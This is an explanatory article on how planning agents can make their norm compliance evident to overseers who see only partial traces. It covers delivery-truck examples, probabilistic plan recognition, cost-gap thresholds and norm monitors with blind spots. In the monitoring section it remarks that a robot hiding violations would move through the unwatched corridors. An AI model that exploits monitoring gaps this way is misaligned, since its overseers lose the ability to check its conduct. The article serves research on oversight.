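# How an AI agent can show that it keeps to norms when its overseer sees only part of what it does

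## What is the agent trying to show, and to whom?

An agent signals normative compliance when it chooses a course of action that breaks no rule and that lets an observer who sees only part of it work out that it breaks none. The idea combines machine ethics, which studies how machines can take account of moral rules in what they do, with automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to find sequences of actions. It matters wherever a machine does most of its work out of sight, because the part an observer sees can fit good and bad conduct equally well.

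The *agent* is the robot or AI system that chooses and carries out the actions. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting situation to the agent's goal. A *norm* is a rule that forbids or requires certain conduct. A plan is *permissible* if it breaks no norm, regardless of what anyone believes about it. The *observer* is the person or system that judges the agent from partial information. An observer that can also stop or correct the agent is better called an *overseer*. The *observation* is whatever part or trace of the plan reaches the observer.

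Benn and Grastien (2021), in *Reducing moral ambiguity in partially observed human–robot interactions*, consider a person who cannot see everything a robot does and is therefore unsure whether it will behave as it morally should. They argue that the robot has to convey that it understands the norms and is committed to them, and that it may have to demonstrate this through its behaviour. They propose a broad constraint that, roughly, the robot should avoid even permissible behaviour if that behaviour could appear impermissible. The same year, Grastien, Benn and Thiébaux (2021), in *Computing Plans that Signal Normative Compliance*, turned this constraint into a problem that a planning program can solve. They claim that an agent should carry out only plans that are "unambiguously permissible", which they call *acceptable*. Both papers make it the agent's job to show that it complies, whereas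 the earlier *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) treated partial observation as a problem for the monitor, which had to reconstruct the actions it missed.

### A truck and a forbidden crossing

A conference poster by Grastien and colleagues presents a small delivery problem. A truck at its depot, D, must deliver a package to T and come back. The short road from D to T runs through C, and a longer one runs through B1. The only norm is that the truck must not cross C with the package on board, though it may cross C empty. The poster gives no reason for the rule, but one could be that the package is dangerous and C is a crowded square.

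Without the norm, the truck would take the short road both ways. The least wasteful trip the norm permits is to go out by the long road, drop the package at T, and return empty through C.

The truck can send the observer a notice from B1. A notice gives only the truck's location, not the time or the direction in which the truck arrived or left. The observer receives the notices in the order the truck sent them, but only after the truck is back at the depot. So at the end of the permissible trip, the observer has a single notice with "B1" on it.

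If the truck had instead driven the same loop in the other direction, it would have gone out through C with the package on board, which the norm forbids, and come home empty by the long road. It would have passed B1 once on that trip too, so the observer would have received the same notice.

| Trip | Truck's load at C | Permissible? | Notice from B1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D – C – T – C – D | package on the way out | no | none |
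| D – B1 – T – C – D | empty | yes | one |
| D – C – T – B1 – D | package | no | one |

Plans that produce the same observation are *matching plans*. The second and third trips in the table match, so an observer who sees only the notice cannot tell them apart. Grastien and colleagues call such conduct morally ambiguous because what the observer sees is compatible with both a permissible plan and an impermissible one.

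A little more information would remove the ambiguity. If the notice included a time, an observer who knew roughly how long each road takes could tell the trips apart, because the permissible trip passes B1 early and the forbidden trip passes it late. The direction of travel would be enough by itself. So would a second notice from T, because notices arrive in order and the observer could see whether the truck passed B1 or T first. The ambiguity matters because the rule depends on whether the truck crosses C before or after it unloads, which a single notice doesn't show. If the rule banned crossing C altogether, both trips would break it, and the observer would not need to know which one took place.

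The observer in this story knows the map, the job, the norm and the places from which notices can come, but it does not see the middle of the trip. Benn and Grastien write about a human watching a robot, but the poster refers only to "another agent", so the observer need not be human. Because the notices arrive only after the truck has returned, the observer cannot act as an overseer during the trip. It can judge afterwards what happened and decide, say, whether to send the same truck tomorrow.

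### Three questions that are easy to run together

Whether the plan was permissible depends on the norm and on what the truck did, not on the observer. A truck that went out by B1 and came home through C complied with the norm even if everybody at the depot is convinced that it did not.

The observer can be certain that the agent kept to its norms only if every plan that could have produced the observation is permissible. In that case, even an observer that was very suspicious at first can be certain. In most realistic settings, some forbidden plan will also match the observation, because an agent with enough freedom can nearly always do something it should not between two sightings. Requiring certainty would therefore rule out almost everything the agent might do, so the observer has to work with probabilities.

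Whether the observer believes what the agent is trying to show depends on the observer's prior beliefs and how it reasons. Two observers can have the same notice and reach different conclusions without either making a logical mistake. An observer may also believe correctly for a bad reason, such as trusting every truck.

The three questions can have different answers. The forbidden trip is impermissible even when a trusting observer believes that no norm was broken, and the permissible trip stays permissible even when an observer suspects a violation. For a plan to be acceptable in the sense of Grastien and colleagues, it must be permissible, and an observer who sees only part of it must infer that it is.

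What the agent is showing is also ambiguous. Grastien and colleagues say that an agent which signals compliance communicates its understanding of the norms and its commitment to them. But they ask the observer to make a narrower inference, about one plan on one occasion. A truck could take an unmistakably permissible route only because the short road was closed that morning. The observer would be right about the trip but would have learned little about the truck's commitment to the norms. To conclude that the truck respects the rule, the observer needs further premises about why it took that route. Benn and Grastien's observer, who is unsure how the robot *will* behave, cares mostly about that conclusion.

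### Guessing a plan from its cost

The standard way for an observer to weigh uncertain explanations is Bayes' rule. An explanation's probability given the evidence is proportional to its probability before the evidence multiplied by the probability that it would produce that evidence. The observer therefore shifts belief toward explanations that would probably have produced what they saw and away from those that would probably have produced something else.

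In the truck example, the trip through C in both directions could not have produced a notice from B1, so the observer can rule it out. The other two trips in the table would each produce the notice (assuming that the truck sends one whenever it passes B1), so the observer's opinion of their relative likelihood stays as it was before the notice came in. Where could that opinion come from if the observer has never watched the truck before?

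Planning research usually bases an observer's expectations of an agent on cost. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, measured in distance, time, fuel, or whatever else the agent is trying to save. A rational agent avoids unnecessary cost, so the observer should expect low-cost plans. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) describes plan recognition as the reverse of planning, which starts with a goal and looks for actions. The observer starts with some of the actions and looks for the goal behind them.

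The simplest example is a building with rooms labelled by letters. The agent starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees it move from A to B and later, after a gap, from F to G. A plan is compatible with such sightings if it contains the observed moves in the order they were seen, with any number of unseen moves in between. At least one shortest route to I contains both moves, and so does at least one shortest route to K, but no shortest route to C does, so the observer rules out C.

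That method is brittle because it treats the agent as perfectly rational, so one wasteful step can eliminate every explanation, including the true one. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner fixed this in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* by assuming only that an agent is more likely to follow more efficient plans than less efficient ones. In their example, an agent crosses a grid of 11 by 11 cells towards one of six goals, without taking a shortest path to any of them. The older method would have rejected all six. The newer one ranks them and updates the ranking as the agent moves. Three goals lead for the first few steps, two lead after step seven (one of them from the original three), and after step eleven the agent's real goal leads alone.

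At first A, B and C seemed the most likely destinations, and later C and D did, but the walker ended at E. An observer who stopped watching after step seven would have been wrong, even though their reasoning was sound.

In the same paper, Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on a set of delivery puzzles with ten possible goals each. When the observer saw a tenth of the actions, the true goal was among the top-ranked ones in 90 per cent of the puzzles, on average tied with one or two others. When it saw three tenths, the true goal was always ranked top, almost always alone. These are good results, but the hidden plans were optimal, so the agents behaved as the method assumes they will.

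The truck's observer has a slightly different task. It already knows that the truck's goal is to deliver the package and return, and it wants to know which plan the truck followed. It can use the same reasoning, listing the plans that match what it observed, giving more weight to the shorter ones, and checking how much of the weight falls on plans that break the norm. The permissible and forbidden trips that match the notice from B1 use the same roads in opposite order. If each road is equally long in both directions, so are the two trips, and an observer that considers only these two and judges by length alone would find them equally likely.

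A different observer might learn more from the same notice. Suppose it starts out thinking that the truck is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful truck always goes out by B1 and returns through C. A careless one takes the short road both ways nine times out of ten, and one time in ten comes home by B1 for some other reason. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) A careful truck is therefore ten times as likely to produce the notice as a careless one, and the observer concludes with a probability of about 91 per cent that the trip was permissible. Both observers calculate correctly, but they make different assumptions about how a rule-breaker would behave, so an agent that wants to reassure its observer has to know, or guess, which assumptions that observer makes.

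Missing notices can also count as evidence, but only about actions that are always recorded. Ramírez and Geffner point out that if an action always appears in the record when an agent performs it, an observer who does not find it there can rule out every plan that contains it. On the poster, the truck *can* send a notice from B1 but does not have to. If it took the permissible route and sent nothing, it would leave an empty record, as would the short forbidden trip through C in both directions. An empty record would therefore look worse for the truck than the notice does, because it also matches the shortest trip of all, which is forbidden.

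The agent can do this reasoning before it sets out. It knows which roads it could take and which notices each trip would leave, so for any permissible trip it can work out which forbidden trips would look the same, and whether a truck trying to keep costs down would plausibly have driven them. Grastien and colleagues add two more places to the map, B2 and B3, from which the truck can also send notices. They show a permissible trip that uses these places, and they label the forbidden trip that matches it "impermissible but irrational". That forbidden trip is possible, but so roundabout that an agent willing to break the norm would have had no good reason to drive it. To leave this more reassuring record, the truck has to give up the cheapest trip that the norm allows.

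## Why should an agent that breaks no norm also show that it breaks none?

A truck that goes out by B1 and comes home through C has broken no rule. One reason for it to use fuel to prove this is that the observer usually can't. An observer with gaps in its view can catch an agent breaking a prohibition, but it can hardly ever confirm that an agent obeyed one.

### What a monitor with blind spots can prove

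*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, by Natalia Criado and Jose Such, is about norm monitors, programs that watch several agents and report which norms they break or fulfil. Watching everything is too expensive, so traffic authorities, for instance, put speed cameras only at a few critical places. Other researchers had proposed adding monitors, or replacing the norms with ones that the existing monitors can check. Neither helps if more monitors are too expensive and the norm is a law or a contract that nobody can rewrite to make monitoring easier. Criado and Such keep the existing norms and monitors, and have the monitor infer the actions it missed.

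Their example is a building with six offices, labelled a to f, and three robots. The only norm forbids a robot to move into an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only the corridors between a and b, b and c, and b and f. The monitor knows that robot 1 starts in a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e. All three then move at once, but the cameras record only robot 1 going from a to b, which breaks no norm because b was empty.

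A step later, a camera records robot 3 leaving office a. Robot 3 must have moved from e to a in the first step, and it broke the norm because a was occupied when that step began (robot 1 was leaving, but under the norm as written, the office still counted as occupied). Nobody ever sees robot 2, but from d it could only have gone to a or e. Both were occupied at the start, so it broke the norm either way. A monitor that relied on the footage of the first step would have missed both violations.

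To do this reasoning, the monitor can list every combination of unseen moves that fits the known facts and accept a move as real only if it appears in all of them. The number of combinations grows exponentially, so Criado and Such also give a faster approximation that takes the robots one at a time. If a robot had only one possible move, it made that move. If it had several and all were forbidden, it broke a norm, though the monitor can't tell which move it made. Both methods are designed to be cautious because the monitor must never report a violation that did not happen.

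The same caution means that the monitor needs less information to report that a prohibition was broken than to report that it was kept. One known forbidden move is enough to report a violation, but to report compliance the monitor has to know what every robot did, since the forbidden move might be the one it missed. With obligations, it needs less information to report compliance. If a robot must call at office b, a single picture of it going there proves that it fulfilled the obligation, while the lack of a picture proves a violation only if the monitor knows every move the robot made. In all other cases the monitor reports "unknown".

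This reasoning also applies beyond robots and corridors. One instance is enough to show that something happened, but only a complete record shows that it never did. The truck's norm is a prohibition, so the observer at the depot could one day receive proof that the truck broke it, but no number of notices from B1 will prove that the truck complied.

Reconstruction does help catch violations. Criado and Such simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots and varied the share of corridors with a camera.

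| Corridors with a camera | Violations found from footage alone | Violations found with the quicker reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 23% |
| 40% | 31% | 52% |
| 60% | 55% | 81% |
| 80% | 78% | 95% |

These figures probably overstate how well the monitor works, because the simulated robots chose their moves at random. A robot trying to hide violations would use the corridors without cameras. The figures also count only the violations that the monitor caught. They don't show how many compliant moves it could confirm as compliant, which is what matters for a robot that breaks no norm.

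In a second experiment, which matters more for capable agents, Criado and Such varied the number of corridors and so the number of moves open to each robot. When there were only as many corridors as offices, reconstruction raised the share of violations found from 51 to 98 per cent. When corridors joined every office to every other, the share rose only from 42 to 56 per cent. The monitor infers the actions it did not see by ruling out alternatives. It can rule out less when an agent can do more, so better inference by the observer helps least with the agents that have the most freedom.

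Unlike the monitor, an agent may be able to choose where it goes out of sight, and it can pick places where every possible move keeps to the norm. Suppose a robot is in an office with two exits, neither with a camera, and both lead to empty offices. The robot keeps to the norm whichever exit it takes, so an observer who knows the floor plan can clear it completely without seeing which one it took. Under Criado and Such's definitions, the robot's compliance would still be "unknown", because the monitor must know the actual move.

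### What it costs to look guilty

A criminal court counts "unknown" in the defendant's favour to protect people from punishment. That reason usually doesn't carry over to a robot, because its observer usually isn't deciding whether to punish it. The manager of the depot has to decide whether to send the same truck tomorrow, and she can decline to send it without accusing it of anything. Criado and Such do give the presumption of innocence a small role. If a monitor has established that an agent broke some norm but not which one, they say it should assume the least important.

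Grastien and colleagues name three harms that can follow when an agent's conduct is ambiguous: a lack of trust, inefficiency, and "dangerous and unnecessary interference". They don't measure these harms, but it is easy to see how each could arise. A manager who can't tell the two trips apart may stop using a truck that has never done anything wrong. Or she may keep it and pay somebody to stand at C, which costs more than a second notice would have. Interference requires an overseer who can act while the job is still going on. For example, an operator who wrongly believes that a hospital robot has skipped a safety check might halt it by remote control in front of the lift, creating a hazard where the robot's own conduct had created none.

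Signalling also matters to others who must plan around the agent, which is why Grastien and colleagues call it vital for coordination and cooperation. For example, a second driver who has to cross C on foot needs to be able to rely on the truck coming through empty, and it is not enough that the truck has in fact always done so.

People may also get the wrong idea of the norm itself. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) deals with robots that take spoken commands and ask a question as soon as a command is ambiguous, before any moral reasoning. Told to break the window, such a robot might ask which window. It has broken no norm, and it might have refused in the end, but the question suggests that it is willing. Jackson and Williams report that such robots can miscommunicate their moral dispositions and can also weaken the way people around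 them perceive or apply the norm. The second effect is more worrying, since it would outlast any particular robot. To avoid both, Jackson and Williams propose that the robot morally assess each possible meaning of the command before it answers.

### Understanding and commitment

Grastien, Benn and Thiébaux want the signal to prevent these harms and also to convey that the agent understands the norms and is committed to them, though understanding and commitment are not equally hard to show.

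Suppose the truck takes the longer trip that leaves an unambiguous record instead of the shortest permitted one. To choose that trip on purpose, its planner has to represent the rule about C, work out what a breach would look like from the depot, and find a route that looks different. A planner that lacked the rule would have no reason to take the detour. The detour is therefore fairly good evidence that the planner understands the rule, provided that the observer knows a shorter trip was available and can rule out other reasons, such as roadworks.

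The detour is weaker evidence of commitment, because a truck that respected the rule only because somebody checks the records would take it too. The two trucks would behave differently when the saving is large and the chance of discovery is small, but the observer knows least about those trips. Benn and Grastien seem right to ask for a demonstration in behaviour, since a robot could say it was committed whether or not it was. But a demonstration supports the claim only gradually, over many trips, and never quite rules out that the truck is merely careful about its records.

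### An old argument about appearances

Benn and Grastien's constraint rules out even permissible behaviour that could appear impermissible. Almost anything could appear impermissible to somebody, so a robot that took the constraint literally could do hardly anything. Benn and Grastien treat it as a starting point and show how to refine it with information about preferences and probabilities, and how to make it stricter or looser depending on one's attitude to risk. A usable version therefore needs some limit on how likely the behaviour may be to appear impermissible.

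People have long been subject to rules like this. *The appearance standard* (Kaptein, 2019) quotes the codes of conduct of IBM, Dell and General Motors, which all tell employees to avoid both impropriety and the appearance of it. The best-known legal version comes from *The King v. Sussex Justices* (King's Bench Division, 1924), whose facts are close to those of the truck case.

In August 1923 a motorcyclist named McCarthy collided with a motorcycle and sidecar ridden by Whitworth. Whitworth's solicitors claimed damages from McCarthy, and the police separately prosecuted McCarthy for dangerous driving. The clerk who usually advised the magistrates on points of law was on holiday, so his brother stood in for him. Both brothers were partners in the firm acting for Whitworth. When the magistrates withdrew to consider their decision, the stand-in went with them. They convicted McCarthy.

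The magistrates swore that they had reached their decision without consulting the clerk and that he had carefully avoided referring to the case. Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, accepted this but still quashed the conviction, because justice must "manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done". He based his ruling on "what might appear to be done" in that room rather than on what the clerk had actually done there.

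As with the truck, the people in the courtroom could see only part of what happened, and two plans matched what they saw. The clerk could have sat silently behind the closed door, or he could have helped to convict the man his firm was suing. Either way, the public would have seen him go out with the magistrates and come back with them. An unambiguous alternative was also available with little trouble. The magistrates said that if anyone had objected at the start, they would have adjourned and arranged for a clerk from a neighbouring district.

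However, the case only partly supports Benn and Grastien. Mr Justice Lush, who agreed with Lord Hewart, also objected that the clerk's position made it impossible for him to give the magistrates impartial advice if they asked for any. Lord Hewart, too, thought the clerk's two roles contradicted each other. The suspicion rested on a real defect in the arrangement, which anybody could have verified. The truck on its permitted trip has no such defect and looks bad only because the notices are uninformative. The court was also willing to overlook the appearance of bias if the person affected had accepted it. It would have upheld the conviction if McCarthy's solicitor had known about the clerk and kept quiet in the hope of an acquittal.

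The requirement of a real basis helps answer the worry that the observer may be prejudiced. If the manager thinks that every truck from a certain firm cheats, no practical route will satisfy her. English courts later answered the corresponding question about judges by asking what a fair-minded and informed observer would conclude, and the same test works here. The truck owes a clear record to an observer who knows the map and the rule and weighs the evidence sensibly, but it doesn't have to remove every suspicion the manager already holds. This settles who is at fault, but a prejudiced overseer can still pull the truck off the road, so an agent that wants to avoid interference still has to consider the overseer it actually has.

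There is also a moral reason to stop short of satisfying everybody, and a famous story about appearances illustrates it. In 62 BC a man disguised himself as a woman and slipped into a women's religious rite at Julius Caesar's house, supposedly to meet Caesar's wife, Pompeia. Caesar divorced her. According to Plutarch, he claimed to know nothing against the intruder but said that his wife must be above suspicion. Julia Driver's 1992 article "Caesar's wife: On the moral significance of appearing good" takes its title from the story.

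Caesar had political reasons to care about appearances. The practical harms already described suggest that there is also a moral reason, because people act on what they believe and can get hurt when it is false. But Pompeia did not create the appearance, could not have dispelled it, and suffered for it anyway. It seems fairer to place the duty to correct appearances on whoever controls what the observer sees and can change it without undue burden. A robot that chooses its own route generally fits that description, whereas its passengers and customers don't. If a care robot stopped visiting a patient because the neighbours were suspicious of the patient, the patient would suffer for an appearance, as Pompeia did.

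Jewish law has a more detailed rule, *marit ayin*, about how an act looks to others. The Torah forbids eating the blood of animals but permits the blood of fish. Fish blood in a bowl looks like animal blood, so the rabbis forbade it too, unless the bowl also contains fish scales. Similarly, a cook may serve meat in almond milk, which looks like a forbidden mixture of meat and dairy, if she puts almonds beside it. Commentators explain the rule in two ways: onlookers may wrongly suspect the person, or they may conclude that the forbidden thing is allowed and start doing it themselves. Jackson and Williams worry that robots may have the same two effects.

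The scales and the almonds are useful precedents because they change what an observer sees without changing the act. The same approach is the best reply to the complaint that the right act sometimes looks wrong. Suppose a robot drags an unconscious man out of a smoky flat, which might look like an assault from across the street. Obligatory acts are also permissible, so Benn and Grastien's constraint, read literally, would have the robot leave him there. They can't want that. The sensible reading is that the robot must do what its norms require and may consider appearances only when choosing among plans that do so. If all of those plans look bad, it can sound an alarm or call the fire brigade, which would serve the same purpose as the fish scales. If that is impossible, it should rescue the man and accept the suspicion.

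In one respect the rabbinic rule goes further than anything Benn and Grastien propose. The Talmud reports Rav's opinion that whatever the sages forbade for the sake of appearances is forbidden even in the innermost room, where nobody can see. That is excessive if the rule's only purpose is to inform an observer. It makes more sense for an agent that can't tell when somebody is watching. A robot, for example, often won't know which cameras in a building are working.

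### When the right thing is to break the norm

The agent discussed so far has broken no norm, but sometimes an agent should break one. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi that speeds in a 50 km/h zone. In one version, the road is empty and dry, and the taxi speeds only to arrive sooner. In another, the passenger has a medical emergency. The paper also describes a robot guide dog whose owner tells it to go forward because the crossing light is green. The dog moves the other way because a car is running the red light. If the dog avoided everything that could look like disobedience, it would lead its owner into the car's path.

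Slavkovik and colleagues call any intentional violation of a norm disobedience and distinguish four types. The taxi in a hurry commits a direct violation, while the taxi with the sick passenger and the guide dog act on a justified exception. Civil disobedience is a public breach by an agent that wants the rule changed and accepts the penalty. The fourth type is trolling, in which the agent wants the penalty and offers no reason, like a car that always speeds because its owner wants to show that he can afford the fines.

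A speed camera would take the same picture of both taxis. Changing the route would not help much, because a taxi in a hurry might take the same streets at the same speed. Even if the norm made an exception for the emergency, so that the second taxi broke nothing, the two trips would still match, and the forbidden one would cost no more than the permitted one. The difference between the taxis is a fact about the passenger, so the observer needs evidence of it.

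Slavkovik and colleagues leave the norm unchanged and handle the exception afterwards. Their system first checks whether the agent broke a norm. If it did, and the agent offers a justification, the system checks that the justification is relevant to the breach, agrees with the agent's account of what happened, and does not conflict with reliable evidence. If the justification passes and the enforcement policy allows a waiver for such cases, the system records the event as "breached_waived", which keeps the breach on record but reduces or removes the sanction. If the justification fails these checks and the case fits no other type, the system treats it as a direct violation.

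That default gives an agent with a good excuse a strong reason to document it. Slavkovik and colleagues describe such agents as indifferent to whether anyone sees the breach, since the agents expect no penalty, but that indifference would be unwise under the paper's own system. The taxi should store the passenger's call for help and report the emergency before it speeds up, because a claim made only after the camera flashes will be harder to check. The guide dog's sensor record of the approaching car would likewise support its excuse.

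It is uncertain how well this would work in practice. Slavkovik and colleagues offer a conceptual design that they have not implemented, and they assume that the institution judging the justifications makes no mistakes. They leave the question of how an agent could contest a wrong decision to later work. Until then, an agent that rightly breaks a norm depends on its evidence even more than the truck does, because the truck can take a different road.

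## When does a plan count as unambiguously permissible?

The truck can take a different road, but its planner needs an exact test for whether the record of a trip is clear enough. Grastien and colleagues require the observer to infer that the plan was permissible, which could mean that she can prove it or only that she ends up fairly sure of it. The test on their poster instead compares the cost of the truck's plan with the cost of the least costly forbidden plan that would have left the same record. A plan can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the designer's choice of test matters.

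### Ruling out every forbidden plan

Under the strictest test, a permissible plan counts as unambiguously permissible only if no impermissible plan would have left the same traces, so the overseer can be certain. Benn and Grastien come close to this test when they tell the robot to avoid behaviour that could appear impermissible, at least if "could" covers every impermissible plan that matches the traces.

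A small map shows how much the strict test demands. Suppose five places lie on a ring road, in the order D, B2, B3, T, C and back to D. Each leg between neighbours costs 1. The truck leaves D with the package and must unload it at T, though it may pass T and come back to unload later. It breaks the norm whenever it enters C with the package. It can send a notice from B2 or B3, at most one per visit, and each notice costs 0.1. The cost of a notice comes from the poster by Grastien and colleagues, while the ring and the cost of a leg are invented to keep the sums short.

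No trip on this map passes the strict test. Before any permitted trip, the truck could have driven from D into C with the package and come back to D, and the depot would have received exactly the same notices. More notices don't help, because the truck could send all of them after it returns from C.

A different kind of information does help. Suppose the depot also reads the truck's mileage and finds that it drove five legs. Only two five-leg trips end back at D, one in each direction round the ring. If the notices came from B2 and then B3, the truck went out by the long road, and the observer can be certain that it kept to the norm. So an agent can sometimes meet the strict test, but whether it can depends at least as much on what the observer records as on the route the agent picks.

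The observer may also be unsure whether the norm applied. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* treats norms as conditional rules, and its monitor checks a norm only when its observations show that the condition holds. That is sensible for a monitor that must never raise a false alarm, but an agent that wants to prove it complied has to treat the norm as applying unless the observer can rule the condition out. If the rule about C covered only explosives and the depot didn't know what was in the box, the observer would have to treat a loaded crossing as a possible breach.

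### Allowing some doubt

Research on anonymity has had the same problem with definitions that consider only what is possible. *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems* calls an action totally anonymous if, as far as the observer can tell, any agent other than the observer could have performed it. With 102 agents, including the observer, an action can meet that definition even if the observer is 99 per cent sure who did it and gives each of the other hundred a probability of only 0.0001. The paper therefore adds a second definition, under which the observer's probability that the agent did it must be below a chosen number α.

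Every alternative explanation helps someone who wants to stay anonymous, but any explanation in which the truck broke the norm counts against the truck. A bound on probability therefore gives the anonymous person more protection than total anonymity does. For the truck, the same bound relaxes the demand to rule out every explanation in which it broke the norm, which it can hardly ever do.

With such a bound, a permissible plan is acceptable if

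P(impermissible plan | observation) ≤ ε

where the left side is the probability, given what the observer has seen, that the agent followed an impermissible plan, and ε is the highest value that still counts as clear enough. The probability equals the weight of the matching forbidden plans divided by the weight of all the matching plans, where a plan's weight expresses how likely the observer thought it before the observation. If ε is zero and every plan has some weight, this is the strict test again.

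This bound appears in neither the poster nor the abstracts of the two 2021 papers, but it accommodates each refinement that Benn and Grastien list. Preferences affect the weights, since an observer who knows what the agent wants to save can guess which plans it would choose. Probabilities replace the bare "could". The observer's attitude to risk sets ε, which is lower for a more risk-averse observer.

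### A gap in cost

Grastien and colleagues use a shorter procedure for the test in their poster. They find the lowest-cost permissible plan and the lowest-cost impermissible plan that produces the same record. They accept the permissible plan if the impermissible one costs more by at least a fixed threshold δ. Otherwise, the planner has to look for a permissible plan with a different record.

The test uses cost to measure whether a forbidden trip, though possible, would have been irrational. If every forbidden trip that fits the record would have cost more than the permitted one, an observer who thinks the truck avoids unnecessary costs can disregard those trips.

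On the ring, the permitted trip D–B2–B3–T–C–D can leave several records, depending on which notices the truck sends.

| Notices sent | Cost of the permitted trip | Cheapest forbidden trip with the same record | Its cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | D–C–T–C–D | 4 | −1 |
| B2 | 5.1 | D–C–T–B3–B2–D | 5.1 | 0 |
| B2, then B3 | 5.2 | D–C–D–B2–B3–T–C–D | 7.2 | 2 |

As in the original puzzle with B1, sending no notice counts against the truck, and sending one leaves a tie. A second notice establishes the order in which the truck visited the two places, so every forbidden trip that fits the notices requires strange extra driving. This costs the truck 0.2, or four per cent of the cost of its trip.

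No plan on this map can give more reassurance than a gap of 2, because the excursion to C at the start adds two legs to any permitted trip and leaves the record unchanged. If a designer sets δ at 2.5, the truck has no acceptable plan, even though it has a permissible one.

### How large should the gap be?

The poster gives no value for δ, and neither it nor the abstracts connect δ with a probability. The connection is easy to derive from an assumption in Ramírez and Geffner's work on plan recognition, which is that the observer gives each plan a probability proportional to e^(−β × cost), where e is about 2.718. In this noisily rational observer model, β expresses how strongly the observer expects the agent to prefer low-cost plans. At β = 0 cost makes no difference, and at a very high β the observer expects the lowest-cost plan almost every time. At β = 2, each additional leg makes a plan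 about 7.4 times less likely, so if one of two roads is a leg longer, the observer expects the agent to take it about 12 per cent of the time.

Suppose for the moment that only one permissible and one impermissible plan match the observation. Write gap for the cost of the impermissible plan minus the cost of the permissible one. The probability of the impermissible plan is its own weight divided by the sum of the two weights. If we divide the top and bottom of that fraction by the weight of the impermissible plan, we get

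P = 1 / (1 + exp(β × gap))

This probability is at most ε when exp(β × gap) is at least (1 − ε)/ε. Taking logarithms and dividing by β turns the condition into a minimum gap:

δ = ln((1 − ε)/ε) / β

So in this simple case, the poster's test is equivalent to the probability bound. At β = 2, the probability that the truck broke the norm is 0.88 after the silent trip, 0.50 after the trip with one notice, and 0.018 after the trip with two notices. A designer who wants this probability to be at most 0.03 would set δ to about 1.74, and only the trip with two notices would pass.

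By the same formula, the required gap grows as the bound ε shrinks. At β = 2, a bound of 0.1 requires a gap of about 1.1, a bound of 0.01 requires about 2.3, and a bound of 0.001 requires about 3.5. The last two gaps cannot be achieved on the ring. The required gap grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so costs alone can never make this kind of observer certain.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) collects the usual justifications for the exponential model of choice. One, from information theory, is that the exponential distribution has the highest entropy of all the distributions that fit certain facts about observed behaviour, which roughly means that it adds the fewest assumptions to those facts. Another treats finding the best option as work that uses energy, so an agent with limited energy sometimes settles for a worse one. The model also satisfies the independence of irrelevant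 alternatives, which means that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer.

That principle allows two plans to be compared without looking at the others, but it fixes only the odds between those two. The observer wants to know how likely it is that *some* forbidden plan took place, so she has to add up the probabilities of all the forbidden plans.

### Counting all the trips

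Four forbidden trips on the ring match the record "B2, then B3" at a cost of 7.2, and none is cheaper:

- D–C–D–B2–B3–T–C–D, where the truck enters C with the package, turns back and then makes the permitted trip.
- D–B2–D–C–T–B3–B2–D, where it sends the first notice from B2, comes back through the depot and then takes the package through C.
- D–C–T–B3–B2–B3–B2–D, where it goes round the wrong way and doubles back to send its notices in the innocent order.
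- D–B2–B3–T–C–T–C–D, where it drives past T without unloading, enters C with the package, and returns to T to unload.

Fifteen permissible plans of the same or lower cost also match. The direct trip costs 5.2. Two plans cost 6.2, use the long road in both directions, and differ only in which visit to B3 produces the notice. The other twelve cost 7.2 and include pointless driving.

At β = 2, if the direct trip has a weight of 1, a plan at 6.2 has a weight of 0.135 and a plan at 7.2 has a weight of 0.018. The weights of the permissible plans add up to about 1.49 and those of the forbidden plans to about 0.073, so the probability of a breach is 0.073 divided by 1.564, or 0.047. If ε is 0.03, this probability is above the bound, even though the trip with two notices passes the poster's test with a gap of 2, which exceeds the δ of 1.74.

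Each trip longer than that is unlikely, but there are many of them, so the probability rises to 0.078 if the observer counts trips of every length. How much this matters depends on β.

| β | One plan of each kind | All plans up to cost 7.2 | All plans of any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.0087 | 0.010 |

The figure is 0.62 at β = 1, even though the truck did nothing wrong and the record is the same in every row. At that β, the observer thinks that the truck might well wander round the ring for hours, and a truck that wanders long enough with a package on board will enter C. Below a β of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the sum grows without limit, because the number of possible trips roughly doubles with each extra leg while the weight of each falls by less than half. The observer then has to assume some limit on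 the length of a trip, such as the distance the truck can go on one tank of fuel.

Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that their method takes the same shortcut. They compare only the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations with the lowest-cost plan that doesn't, treating each as representative of its group. In their example, an agent can reach a goal by four plans of equally low cost, only one of which fits what the observer saw. Under the assumption about costs, the observation should be a third as likely as its absence, but the shortcut makes the two equally likely. Ramírez and Geffner consider the approximation reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and the best plans are unique or differ in cost. The truck's case meets neither condition very well at β = 2, because the lowest-cost forbidden trip is one of four.

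A designer who wants to keep the simple test can add a margin of ln(k)/β to the required gap, where k is the number of forbidden plans tied for shortest. With four such plans at β = 2, the margin is 0.69 and raises δ from 1.74 to 2.43, so the test correctly rejects the trip with two notices. The margin can still be too small because it leaves out all the longer forbidden trips, or too large because it leaves out the additional permissible ones.

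Even the full count depends on which plans are treated as separate. *LESS is More* (2020) gives a simple example. If one path leads left and an equally good one leads right, the exponential model gives each a probability of 0.5. If we add two more paths nearly the same as the one on the right, each of the four gets 0.25. The probability of going left has halved, although the person's reasons for going left haven't changed. *LESS is More* argues that this happens all the time with movement through continuous space, where any path has infinitely many near-copies, and proposes a model that corrects for similarity between paths.

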